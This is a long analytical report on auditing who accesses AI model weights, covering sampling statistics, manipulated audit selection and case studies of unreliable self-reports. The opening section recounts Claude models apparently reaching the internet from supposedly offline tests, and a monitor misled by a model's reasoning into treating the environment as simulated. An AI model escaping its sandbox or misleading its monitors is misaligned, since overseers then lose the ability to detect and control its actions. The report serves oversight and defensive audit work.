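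The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts all that time. Nobody was looking for it, because both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, believed the test machines had no internet connection. The two affected organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything either. Outside data can therefore fail to reveal an incident, just as the company's own data can, if nobody has a reason to examine it.

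The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. As with the filtered list of 212 accounts described earlier, the search could be thorough only within the list it started from.

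Anthropic then searched far more widely, through roughly 481 million transcripts, and published the results on September 9. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported them the next day. Software first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

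This is much better evidence of completeness than the July search, because Anthropic no longer relied on its beliefs about which tests had a connection. Finding the four known incidents again is limited evidence, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An auditor who uses an AI model to read logs should test whether text in the logs can mislead it. Network traffic records would help, since they do not depend on how the model described its actions.

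#### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned from the press that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced its plan to release the model to a few companies. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

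This and the API key incident described earlier are probably the same, since both took place in April and involved contractors. Anthropic said it closed that route the day it learned of it, while Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. If both accounts are right and describe the same incident, Anthropic learned of the access only around the time the press did.

Anthropic's records of weight access for April could be complete without mentioning this group. To check access through vendors, the auditor would need to compare the log of who sent prompts with a list of every key that works on the model that names the person or company holding each key.

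## What a clean sample shows

Even a complete list of accesses to the weights may be too long for an auditor to examine entry by entry. The company in the earlier example had 5,000 reading sessions in one quarter. Software can match times and account names quickly, but a person may need twenty minutes to judge whether the reason on a form makes sense. Auditors therefore often examine a sample to estimate a control's failure rate. A sample without exceptions can be good evidence that staff usually follow the procedure, but it is poor evidence that nobody ever broke it.

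### How auditors sample a control

Auditors use attribute sampling for yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone approved an access before it began. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives current instructions in GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026). Applied to weight access, they come to five steps:

1. Define an exception, for example a reading session that began before an authorised person approved it.
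2. Define the population, such as every reading session from January to June, and test whether the list is complete.
3. Choose a tolerable exception rate, the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control.
4. Draw items at random from the whole population.
5. Count the exceptions and find out what caused each one.

Under the FRC's definition, the auditor sets the tolerable rate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who relies heavily on the sample might choose 5% or less, and one who also has other tests might choose 10% or more. At 5%, the auditor would accept up to 50 unapproved sessions in 1,000, which may be reasonable if the paperwork was late but not if weights were stolen.

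GAO accepts a sample of 45 items with no exceptions as giving 90% confidence that the exception rate does not exceed a tolerable rate of 5%. The PCAOB uses 60 items in its example. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and calculated that their policies led to samples of 22 to 59 items. The firms usually planned for no exceptions.

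GAO considers 90% confidence enough because auditors normally also learn about a control from other work, including direct tests of the accounts. An auditor of weight access has less of this other evidence, because nothing is missing after weights are stolen, so a count would not reveal the theft.

If the company can't find an approval form and no other procedure shows whether approval was given, the auditor should normally count the item as an exception. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing forms. GAO also warns auditors not to extend a failed sample and judge the enlarged sample by the ordinary tables. Suppose a control fails 5% of the time. It has about a 10% chance of passing a test of 45 items with no exceptions allowed. If the auditor responds to a single exception by testing 33 more items, and passes the control if those are all clean, its overall chance of passing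 rises to about 14%.

### The highest rate that a clean sample allows

Suppose a share *p* of all accesses break the rule. A randomly chosen access then has a 1 − *p* chance of passing the test, and *n* of them all pass with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the population is much larger than the sample. To find the upper limit at 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

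(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For a sample of 25 items, the limit is 11.3%. An auditor who samples 25 of 1,000 accesses and finds no exceptions therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that roughly 110 of the 1,000 were unapproved. The true rate may well be zero, but the sample is too small to show it. With 59 items, the limit falls to just below 5%.

An upper limit on the rate of improper access does little to rule out a single theft. If exactly one of the 1,000 accesses was a theft, a random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it.

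| Items tested, with no exceptions | Upper limit on the exception rate, at 95% confidence | Chance of including a single bad access among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |

If five of the 1,000 accesses are bad, a sample of 25 has only about a 12% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance of including a single bad access, the auditor would have to test 950.

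A clean sample should change the auditor's mind very little about a single theft. If the chance of a theft was 10% beforehand and the sample would miss it 97.5% of the time, the chance after a clean sample is 9.8%, using the formula from the earlier example of clean logs.

### From "no exceptions" to "no unauthorised access"

Someone who reads "no exceptions" in an audit report may conclude that nobody gained unauthorised access to the weights. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

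- The population included every access to the weights.
- The auditor would recognise an unauthorised access from its record.
- If a sample has no exceptions, the population has none either.

Even if the records are complete and true, a clean sample does not show that no theft occurred, because a population that contains a theft can easily produce a clean sample. Only testing the whole population removes this uncertainty. If the log has a gap, the population also leaves out some accesses, and a convincing lie on a request form could prevent the auditor from recognising an unauthorised one.

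The auditor could defend a narrower statement: "We tested 25 of 1,000 accesses, chosen at random, and found no exceptions. At 95% confidence, the exception rate is below 11.3%." Reports do not always give readers the numbers they need to calculate this limit. Under an older PCAOB interpretation on service organisation reports, the auditor had to disclose whether the tests covered a sample or every item, but did not have to disclose the population size. The interpretation listed the sample size among the details to include when there were relevant exceptions. A reader of a clean report might therefore not know whether the auditor had tested 25 items or 250.

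Auditors also need to interpret any exception they find. The PCAOB points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, and an engineer who read the weights without approval may likewise have made an honest mistake. But if someone bypassed approval deliberately, a low rate of exceptions gives little reassurance. The PCAOB expects auditors to consider the implications of a deliberate irregularity more broadly than those of an error.

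### How selection can mislead

These calculations assume that every access had the same chance of entering the sample and that nobody changed the records after the draw. The company can undermine both assumptions, sometimes without meaning to.

The company usually supplies the list from which the auditor draws a sample. In an example from *SOC 2 Challenges*, by the accounting firm Keiter, the auditor samples the company's own list of departed employees to check that they lost computer access. No sample from the earlier spreadsheet of 212 accounts, however large, could have included any of the 48 accounts that the query had filtered out.

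The dates of the sampled items matter because controls can lapse for a few weeks. If the company knows that the auditor always tests June, staff may be careful only in June. The PCAOB therefore recommends a method that can select items from the entire audit period.

The company may also choose which systems the audit covers. A clean sample from the main storage system is no evidence about test machines where engineers share a password.

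#### Repaired files at KPMG

A company that learns which items the auditor has selected can repair those items and leave the others alone. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, did this when its own audits were inspected. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year and, according to the legal news site JD Supra, does not tell the firm which ones until shortly before the inspection.

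In September 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits it had inspected. According to *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019), a summary of the case by the law firm Debevoise, three partners in KPMG's national office responded by recruiting PCAOB employees to help the firm find out which audits were due for inspection, how they were selected, and what the inspectors would focus on.

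KPMG staff then revised working papers for some audits after the firm had issued its reports on them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that this led to a "substantial improvement" in KPMG's 2016 inspection results. The partners' group obtained the list again in 2017, but others at the firm discovered the scheme and reported it before anyone could change the relevant papers.

The revisions made the 2016 results a poor guide to the audits nobody had inspected. The same could happen with weight access. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accesses have no approval. A random sample of 25 would include about five of them, so a manager with a few days' warning of which accesses were sampled would need to write only about five approvals to produce a clean sample. The auditor would then report an exception rate below 11.3% when the true rate was 20%.

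### Taking control of the selection

An auditor can prevent most of this by doing four things in the right order:

1. Fix the population. The auditor obtains the full list of accesses, tests it for completeness and keeps a copy before telling anyone which items to expect. If the company has already lodged the log's hash with an outsider, the auditor can also check that the list matches the log as it stood then.
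2. Draw the sample at random afterwards, using a method that the company cannot predict or influence.
3. Demand the items at once. The auditor opens the selected tickets in the ticket system during the same visit, including their edit histories, and does not wait for someone to send copies.
4. Test systems outside the stated scope, especially those that hold copies of the weights or can connect to the systems that do.

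If the auditor drew the sample before fixing the population, the company could remove an awkward item from the list and say it had never belonged there. The company could also manipulate the draw itself. Sampling software often starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always selects the same items. In the example with 200 unapproved accesses, roughly one seed in 300 gives a clean sample of 25. An employee who chose the seed could find such a seed in seconds by trying different numbers.

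Auditors do not always draw samples at random, even when they could. Five of the six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allowed "haphazard" selection, in which a person picks items without a deliberate pattern, and only one of those five said it required a larger sample to compensate when testing controls. People who try to pick without bias may still favour files that are easy to find or understand. A spreadsheet can draw a random sample in moments, so auditors of weight access have little reason to accept that risk.

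Deciding what to test outside the scope takes more judgement. In a manual on information-system controls, GAO (2026) gives the example of an auditor who may decide to examine a timekeeping system outside a payroll system's official boundary because the payroll relies on its data. GAO also has auditors look for other routes into a system, such as remote access, file transfers and connections to outside parties. An auditor of weight access could start from the network diagram and pick two or three machines that can reach the weights but do not appear in the company's description of the audit.

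The company may reasonably object to the cost and to unannounced demands for sensitive files. Auditors can agree with the company in advance on who will be available and how to protect the files, without revealing which items or additional systems they will check.

### Testing every record by software

If the records are electronic, a program can compare every access with its approval. The PCAOB found in its research on audit technology that some auditors already analyse entire populations of transactions, mainly to identify risks but increasingly also to test the details of every item.

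The PCAOB accepts sampling because testing everything usually costs more than it is worth to remove the remaining uncertainty. If the cost of full testing and the consequences of a mistake do not justify accepting that uncertainty, the auditor has to examine all the data. This is rare in financial audits, but the case for it is strong in audits of weight access, because one theft may be enough to lose control of a model, and matching log entries to forms costs little per entry once the matching program is written.

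Building the program may take weeks, because the ticket system, identity system and access log may use different account names and clocks. The auditor then has to investigate false alarms. Suppose the program checks 1,000 accesses, one of which is a theft. It has a 90% chance of flagging the theft, and it also flags 3% of the proper accesses, or about 30. Investigating the flags takes about ten hours at twenty minutes each. Reading 25 random files would take a little over eight hours and have only a 2.5% chance of including the theft. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 950 files, which would take more than 300 hours.

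Even with these invented figures, which favour the program, only about one flag in 34 would be the theft. After clearing twenty innocent flags, an investigator may expect the next one to be innocent too. Until recently, PCAOB standards explained how to evaluate a sample but not how to deal with items flagged in a test of the whole population. The 2024 amendments added considerations for investigating those items. An auditor should decide before running the program what evidence will clear a flag, because a long list may otherwise tempt the auditor to accept weak explanations.

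Even a program that checks every record cannot flag a theft that is missing from the access log. The PCAOB also warns that an auditor can test every item and still miss an error by using an unsuitable procedure. For instance, a program that compares only the times of approvals and accesses would pass a request that gave a false reason.

### Where sampling works well

A sample is a quick way to find out whether a control works routinely. If 20% of accesses lack approval, a random sample of 25 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. At 10%, the chance is about 93%. An auditor can discover a widespread failure in about a day, before spending weeks on software, and a clean result is useful evidence that the failure is not that common.

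A person can also read 25 files much more closely than 1,000. The auditor can ask the approver what a vague reason meant, check whether the named project existed, and notice that a request for one model led to access to another. Some AI systems can now read large numbers of forms, but someone still has to check their judgements, and reviewing a random sample of the forms they passed is a practical way to do that.

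Sampling is less suited to controls that software applies automatically, and Christensen and colleagues found that firms used it less often for them. If the ticket system blocks requests with only one approver, the auditor can learn more by testing that block and checking whether anyone changed the setting during the period than by reading more completed forms.

An auditor can also divide the population by risk. The PCAOB expects auditors testing account balances to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 accesses came from administrators, emergency accounts and service accounts. The auditor could read the files for all 60 and for a random 25 of the other 940, or 85 files in total. The auditor would then be certain to read the file for a theft recorded among the 60, but would still have less than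 a 3% chance of reading the file for a theft by an ordinary engineer.

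## How self-reports have fared when someone checked

An auditor could skip much of this sampling and matching if companies' own accounts of their compliance usually proved right. Few fields have measured how often these accounts are right, because doing so requires an independent check. The nuclear plants checked their round logs only after a supervisor became suspicious. A better measurement comes from factory pollution in India, where researchers checked auditors' reports and also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

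### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and boiler gases, and reports the readings. The scheme looked strict on paper because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

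In practice, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They studied all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in two regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the ordinary system. In 2009 and 2010, the treatment group's audits differed in four ways:

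- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

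Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors that this might happen. The researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The percentages below combine the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| | Ordinary system | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit when re-measured | 55.7% | 61.5% |
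| Readings within the limit according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference, which the study counts as false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, about a third of the "compliant" readings under the ordinary system were false, compared with about one in twelve under the new one. A "compliant" reading from an ordinary auditor raised the chance that the plant was within the limit from 56% to only 66%.

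The readings for airborne particles suggest that ordinary auditors were making up numbers. The auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that band. If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

Advance notice of audit visits probably explains little of the gap between what the auditors recorded and what the colleges found later. The plants knew the dates, so some may have run their pollution controls harder on those days, in which case even an honest auditor would have recorded less pollution than the colleges did. But plants in the treatment group also knew the dates, and the gap there was much smaller.

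Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 in the second. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants, so the treatment group had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so even a fifth of a standard deviation was substantial. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

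The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

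#### Who pays, and what else changed

The treatment in this experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the risk of a second measurement all at once, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of having someone other than the client pay the auditor, although people sometimes cite it as proof that this makes auditors tell the truth.

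The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would give, because something else could have changed at the same time.

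The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If the plant can choose next year's auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally checks their work. If a developer paid for an audit of weight access through a neutral fund but chose the auditor itself and allowed no second check, it would have adopted only a small part of what worked in Gujarat.

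### Defence contractors' assessments of themselves

Companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information for the US Defense Department must follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements that includes rules on who may access data. Following these requirements is much closer to controlling access to model weights than measuring smoke is. Each company scores itself, and a perfect score is 110.

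In the 2020 version of its assessment method, the department gives a contractor's own assessment a confidence level of "Low" because it is "a self-generated score" (DoD, 2020). The rating depends only on who did the assessment, so a careful contractor gets the same rating as a careless one. When the department wants more confidence, it sends its own staff to do the assessment.

The Defense Department's inspector general, DoD OIG, published five audits from 2018 to 2023 that found contractors applied the rules inconsistently, and since 2022 it has also supported five investigations. In one audit, which covered universities and other research contractors, it called for better protection of data on removable media, better physical security, and written, tested incident response plans. The weakness with removable media would matter for model weights too, because totals of network traffic don't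 include copies made to a portable drive.

The inspector general also found that no one was scheduled to check for these problems. A new rule on assessments did not apply to existing contracts, including those in the audit, so the inspector general warned that the weaknesses "could remain undetected". The official responsible for contracting policy objected that extending the checks would require new rules and impose a heavy burden. The inspector general replied that contracting officers already had the authority to order the checks.

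#### Why these findings don't give a failure rate

Five critical audits show that the problem recurred, but not how common it was among contractors overall. An audit of research contractors may also be a poor guide to companies that build aircraft. Slides by the department's own assessors (DIBCAC, 2022) rank the ten requirements they most often found unmet. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how many companies failed.

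A press release by HCRS (2023), a company that sells compliance services, repeats a claim from another such company, FutureFeed, that 75% of contractors who reported full compliance turned out to be wrong. Without the original audits, nobody can tell how many contractors this figure covers or how the auditors picked them.

The share of checked reports that turn out to be false could differ greatly from the share of all reports that are false, depending on how investigators choose which companies to check. Suppose 1,000 companies report full compliance and 50 of the reports are false. If investigators follow up tips about 40 of those companies and find 30 false reports, then 75% of the reports they checked were false, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

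In a 2026 industry survey reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 63% of contractors that had already undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had hired help to prepare, and most presumably expected to pass. If the other 37% failed at first, they had been too confident. But these contractors were assessed before the department required it, and they reported their own results, so the rate for other contractors could easily be higher or lower.

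Some US defense contractors doubt their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* describes companies whose self-assessed scores had risen but whose confidence in those scores had not risen as much.

#### What the certification programme now requires

The department had planned to add outside checks through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Some contracts would have required an assessment by a certified private assessor from November 10, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Government assessors would have begun checking companies at the programme's highest level a year later.

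The department paused the private assessments on July 13, 2026, before they became mandatory. In a memo of September 3, it told contracting officers to remove the requirement from contracts but keep the underlying security obligations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations during the pause. The pause was still in place on November 18, when small contractors testified to Congress about the programme, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

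The main objection was cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The two groups can face different requirements, so the assessor's fee may not explain the whole difference. Even a small company that assesses itself has to spend a lot on security and paperwork.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected that an assessment only shows whether a company complied on the day it was assessed. That is a fair criticism of any audit that tests a control once, but replacing the outside assessor with the company's own staff doesn't solve the problem, because a self-assessment can go out of date just as quickly.

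### Facebook's outside assessors

Facebook's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, led to an order requiring the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have a "qualified, objective, independent" professional assess it, first in 2013 and then every two years. The accounting firm PwC wrote the 2013, 2015 and 2017 assessments (PwC, 2013, 2015, 2017).

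PwC ran its own tests of Facebook's privacy controls. Its 2015 report sets out the tests and their results alongside Facebook's assertions and controls, and summarizes PwC's interviews. In its 2017 report, PwC concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" over the two years to February 2017.

Between 2014 and 2016, however, the data firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the personal data of an estimated 87 million Facebook users. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained the 2017 report through a freedom of information request, pointed out that PwC wrote it after this had happened, and that the collection fell within the periods the 2015 and 2017 assessments covered.

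After a year-long investigation, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. According to FTC (2019), Facebook used deceptive disclosures and settings that let it share people's information with apps their friends had downloaded, and did too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations.

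PwC offered "reasonable assurance" about a set of controls, which is a weaker claim than saying that no data had left improperly, so these events do not prove that its tests were careless or its results wrong. An assessor can find every control on a company's list working and still miss a problem if the list omits an important route, such as apps run by other companies. Similarly, an auditor of weight access who tested only the request forms would miss the hosting partners.

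The 2019 order tried to correct this by making the reports depend less on the client, which was also the aim of the changes in Gujarat. Future assessments had to use the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". The order also let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and barred Facebook from misleading them.

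### Staff access at Twitter

The dispute over Twitter was about staff access to user data. A privacy settlement with the FTC, which took effect as an order in 2011, required Twitter to have reasonable safeguards for users' personal information. Excessive staff access had been one of the FTC's original complaints.

In July 2022, Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had fired as head of security early that year, filed complaints with the FTC and two other federal bodies. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees, including every engineer, had excessive access to the live service and user data, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* He added in his written disclosure, quoted by CNN (2022), that there was "no logging of who went into the environment or what they did". Colleagues had told him that Twitter had never complied with the FTC's 2011 order, according to the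 Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to federal regulators on Twitter whistleblower allegations*.

Twitter called this "a false narrative" full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies, in a statement that ASIS International quoted. In a more detailed reply carried by ABC 17 News, the company said that engineering and product staff could access the live service only with a specific business justification, and that staff in departments such as finance and sales could not access it. It also said that automated checks kept out laptops with outdated software, and that employees could change the live product only after their code had met record-keeping and review requirements.

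Zatko's account and Twitter's reply are less contradictory than they sound. Twitter described who was allowed access, while Zatko described how many people had it and whether anyone recorded what they did. A company can require a business justification from every engineer and still give access to all of them. The records Twitter mentioned covered changes to the code, and an employee can read a user's data without changing any code.

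An auditor could have settled much of the disagreement with a planned access like those described earlier, by having an engineer open an agreed test account and then asking for the record. If Zatko was right, the company would have had no record to produce, and the only evidence of who had looked at what would have been a list of justifications.

The FTC may have had little evidence of its own. Loyola University Chicago's *Twitter Whistleblower Exposes FTC’s Ineffective Efforts to Protect User Data* refers to interviews in which current and former FTC officials said the agency lacked the money and staff to monitor its orders closely. Eleven years after the order, the FTC's best lead on staff access came from someone who had worked at the company.

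In 2023 a second former insider, an engineer, told the FTC that the weaknesses remained and that Twitter knew about them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023), both complaints described controls so weak that any of Twitter's thousands of employees could take over a user's account. The second complaint makes Zatko's claims more credible, especially if the engineer saw the systems personally. But it came after those claims had received wide publicity, and neither complaint is a regulator's finding.

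Insiders can reveal gaps that an auditor would never find in the records, since they know which systems produce no records. But they may have a grievance or see only part of the company. An auditor can treat their claims like an unusual pattern in a log, as a reason to run a particular test.

### Telling error from fraud

A false self-report may be a lie, or it may come from a misunderstood rule, an outdated list or an assumption that another team had done the work. A defence contractor with 110 requirements to interpret can easily get some wrong without trying to deceive anyone. Error is probably much more common than fraud, but nobody can measure this well because successful fraud goes undetected.

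If a company's list omits an account that can read the weights, the auditor cannot rely on the list, whatever the reason for the omission. The reason does affect which other records the auditor can trust. A clerk who forgot to list the account will probably have left it in the identity system, where the auditor can find it, but someone who hid it on purpose may have changed both records.

Errors that mostly favour a company are good evidence of a biased process but weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an auditor finds 12 errors in a developer's access records, and 11 of them make the developer look better. If each error were equally likely to help or harm the developer, at least 11 of 12 would be favourable only about three times in 1,000. But honest staff can produce the same pattern if they investigate results that look bad, correct the ones that are wrong, and don't question results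 that look good.

The clustering in Gujarat is harder to explain innocently, because a careless auditor would not keep reporting figures just below the legal limit. Even so, an auditor may have skipped the measurement to save money and written down a number that would cause no trouble. That is still fabrication, but the auditor may never have known that the plant was breaking the law.

Enforcement cases often leave open what a company knew about its own compliance, because a settlement ends the case before a court decides. In November 2026, two defence and aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they claimed payment while knowing they did not meet cybersecurity requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the alleged failures included missing security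 plans and inaccurate assessments, and the government did not identify any particular breach.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

None of these cases gives a rate that an auditor could apply to an AI developer's records. The Facebook and Twitter cases are well known because something went wrong or someone complained, while thousands of accurate self-reports attracted no attention. The Gujarat experiment comes closest to avoiding this problem because it covered every eligible plant in two regions. But the control plants that the colleges re-measured were not chosen purely at random, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the treatment group.

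Unlike the factories, AI developers also have a commercial reason to control access and know who reads the files. Pollution mostly harms other people, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen loses something it spent heavily to create. The access log is also written by software, and inventing entries takes more effort than writing a false number on a form.

This is a good argument that developers will try to protect their weights, but a weaker one that they will report every gap. A company that discovers 16 unapproved grants has good reason to revoke them, but telling an auditor could lose it a customer or prompt questions from a regulator. The company may also have less interest in security than the public does, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

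Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries, but they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor. They accept that an audit firm with a valuable reputation may behave better than the small firms in Gujarat, but point out that a market dominated by a few well-known firms has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States. An AI developer that hires a famous auditor therefore reduces the problem, probably by a useful amount, but does not remove it.

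The second check is the part of the experiment that would transfer most easily to audits of weight access. Although a second team can't revisit a past access the way the colleges revisited a boiler, it can repeat the auditor's work from preserved copies of the records. Suppose an auditor has matched 200 accesses with their approvals, and a team that neither the developer nor the auditor chose rechecks 40 of them, selected at random. If the auditor had wrongly passed 20 of the 200, the team would have about a 99% chance of drawing at least one of those.

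Auditors may do better work if they expect such a check. In Gujarat, auditors under the ordinary system appeared to report more accurately at other plants after the colleges re-measured one of their clients, though the evidence is tentative. The second team would need its own copy of the original logs, so that it does not miss records left out of the auditor's file.

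## What outside reviewers of AI developers can check now

In Gujarat, the researchers could send a second team to a factory because the regulator backed them. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which outsiders to admit and what those outsiders may read and publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave reviewers much more access than before. But most of these reviewers study how the models behave, and few have a task that would lead them to check who has read or copied the weights.

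### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit of an AI developer supports. Miles Brundage, the lead author, ran policy research at OpenAI and now heads the auditing institute AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now review OpenAI's models. They know the practical difficulties firsthand, but they may also gain work if developers accept more audits.

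The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word:

| Level | Trust in the company | Typical length | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The auditor takes its statements largely at face value | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes no active deception | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
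| AAL-3, high | The auditor has continuous access and checks all important claims, but assumes that the monitoring works | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The auditor allows for a company that is trying to deceive | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain. The last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. The group recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few leading companies. The costs are for whole audits, which also cover risks such as model misuse, so checking only weight-access approvals should cost much less.

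#### The same approvals at each level

Suppose a developer claims that a second person approved every access to its weights from January to June. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the access policy, study the organisation chart and interview the head of security, who would confirm in writing that staff followed the policy. The auditor might notice a badly designed rule, but Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. They also accept that such a review would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

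At AAL-2, the auditor could draw a random sample from the access log, open the matching tickets, watch an administrator extract the list of accounts and interview the approvers. The auditor would probably find the 16 grants without a form in the earlier example, because nobody had tried to hide them. The auditor would probably miss an administrator who had deleted log entries, or a storage area the company had left off its list, because the auditor assumes the sampled areas are typical of the rest.

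A hypothetical example shows how assuming that companies are honest limits an AAL-2 audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have broken their own access rules. In 80 cases the cause is carelessness, and in 20 the company is hiding what happened. If the audit catches three-quarters of the careless cases and none of the hidden ones, it finds 60 violations and leaves 940 developers with a clean audit. Of those 940, 20 have careless violations and 20 are hiding violations. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a careless violation from 8% to 2.1%, but the chance of a hidden one rises slightly, from 2% to 2.1%. Whatever the numbers, a clean result is not evidence against concealment if the audit cannot detect it.

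An AAL-3 auditor would have standing access to the identity system and the logs, so a program could check each reading of the weights against the approvals soon after it happened. The auditor could also examine any other system without asking to expand the audit's scope, including the three unexplained storage areas on the cloud provider's bill in the earlier example. Someone other than the company has to pay for an AAL-3 audit, and an oversight body can inspect the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The audit still depends on the monitoring system, so this auditor, like the others, would not detect an administrator who could secretly stop it from recording.

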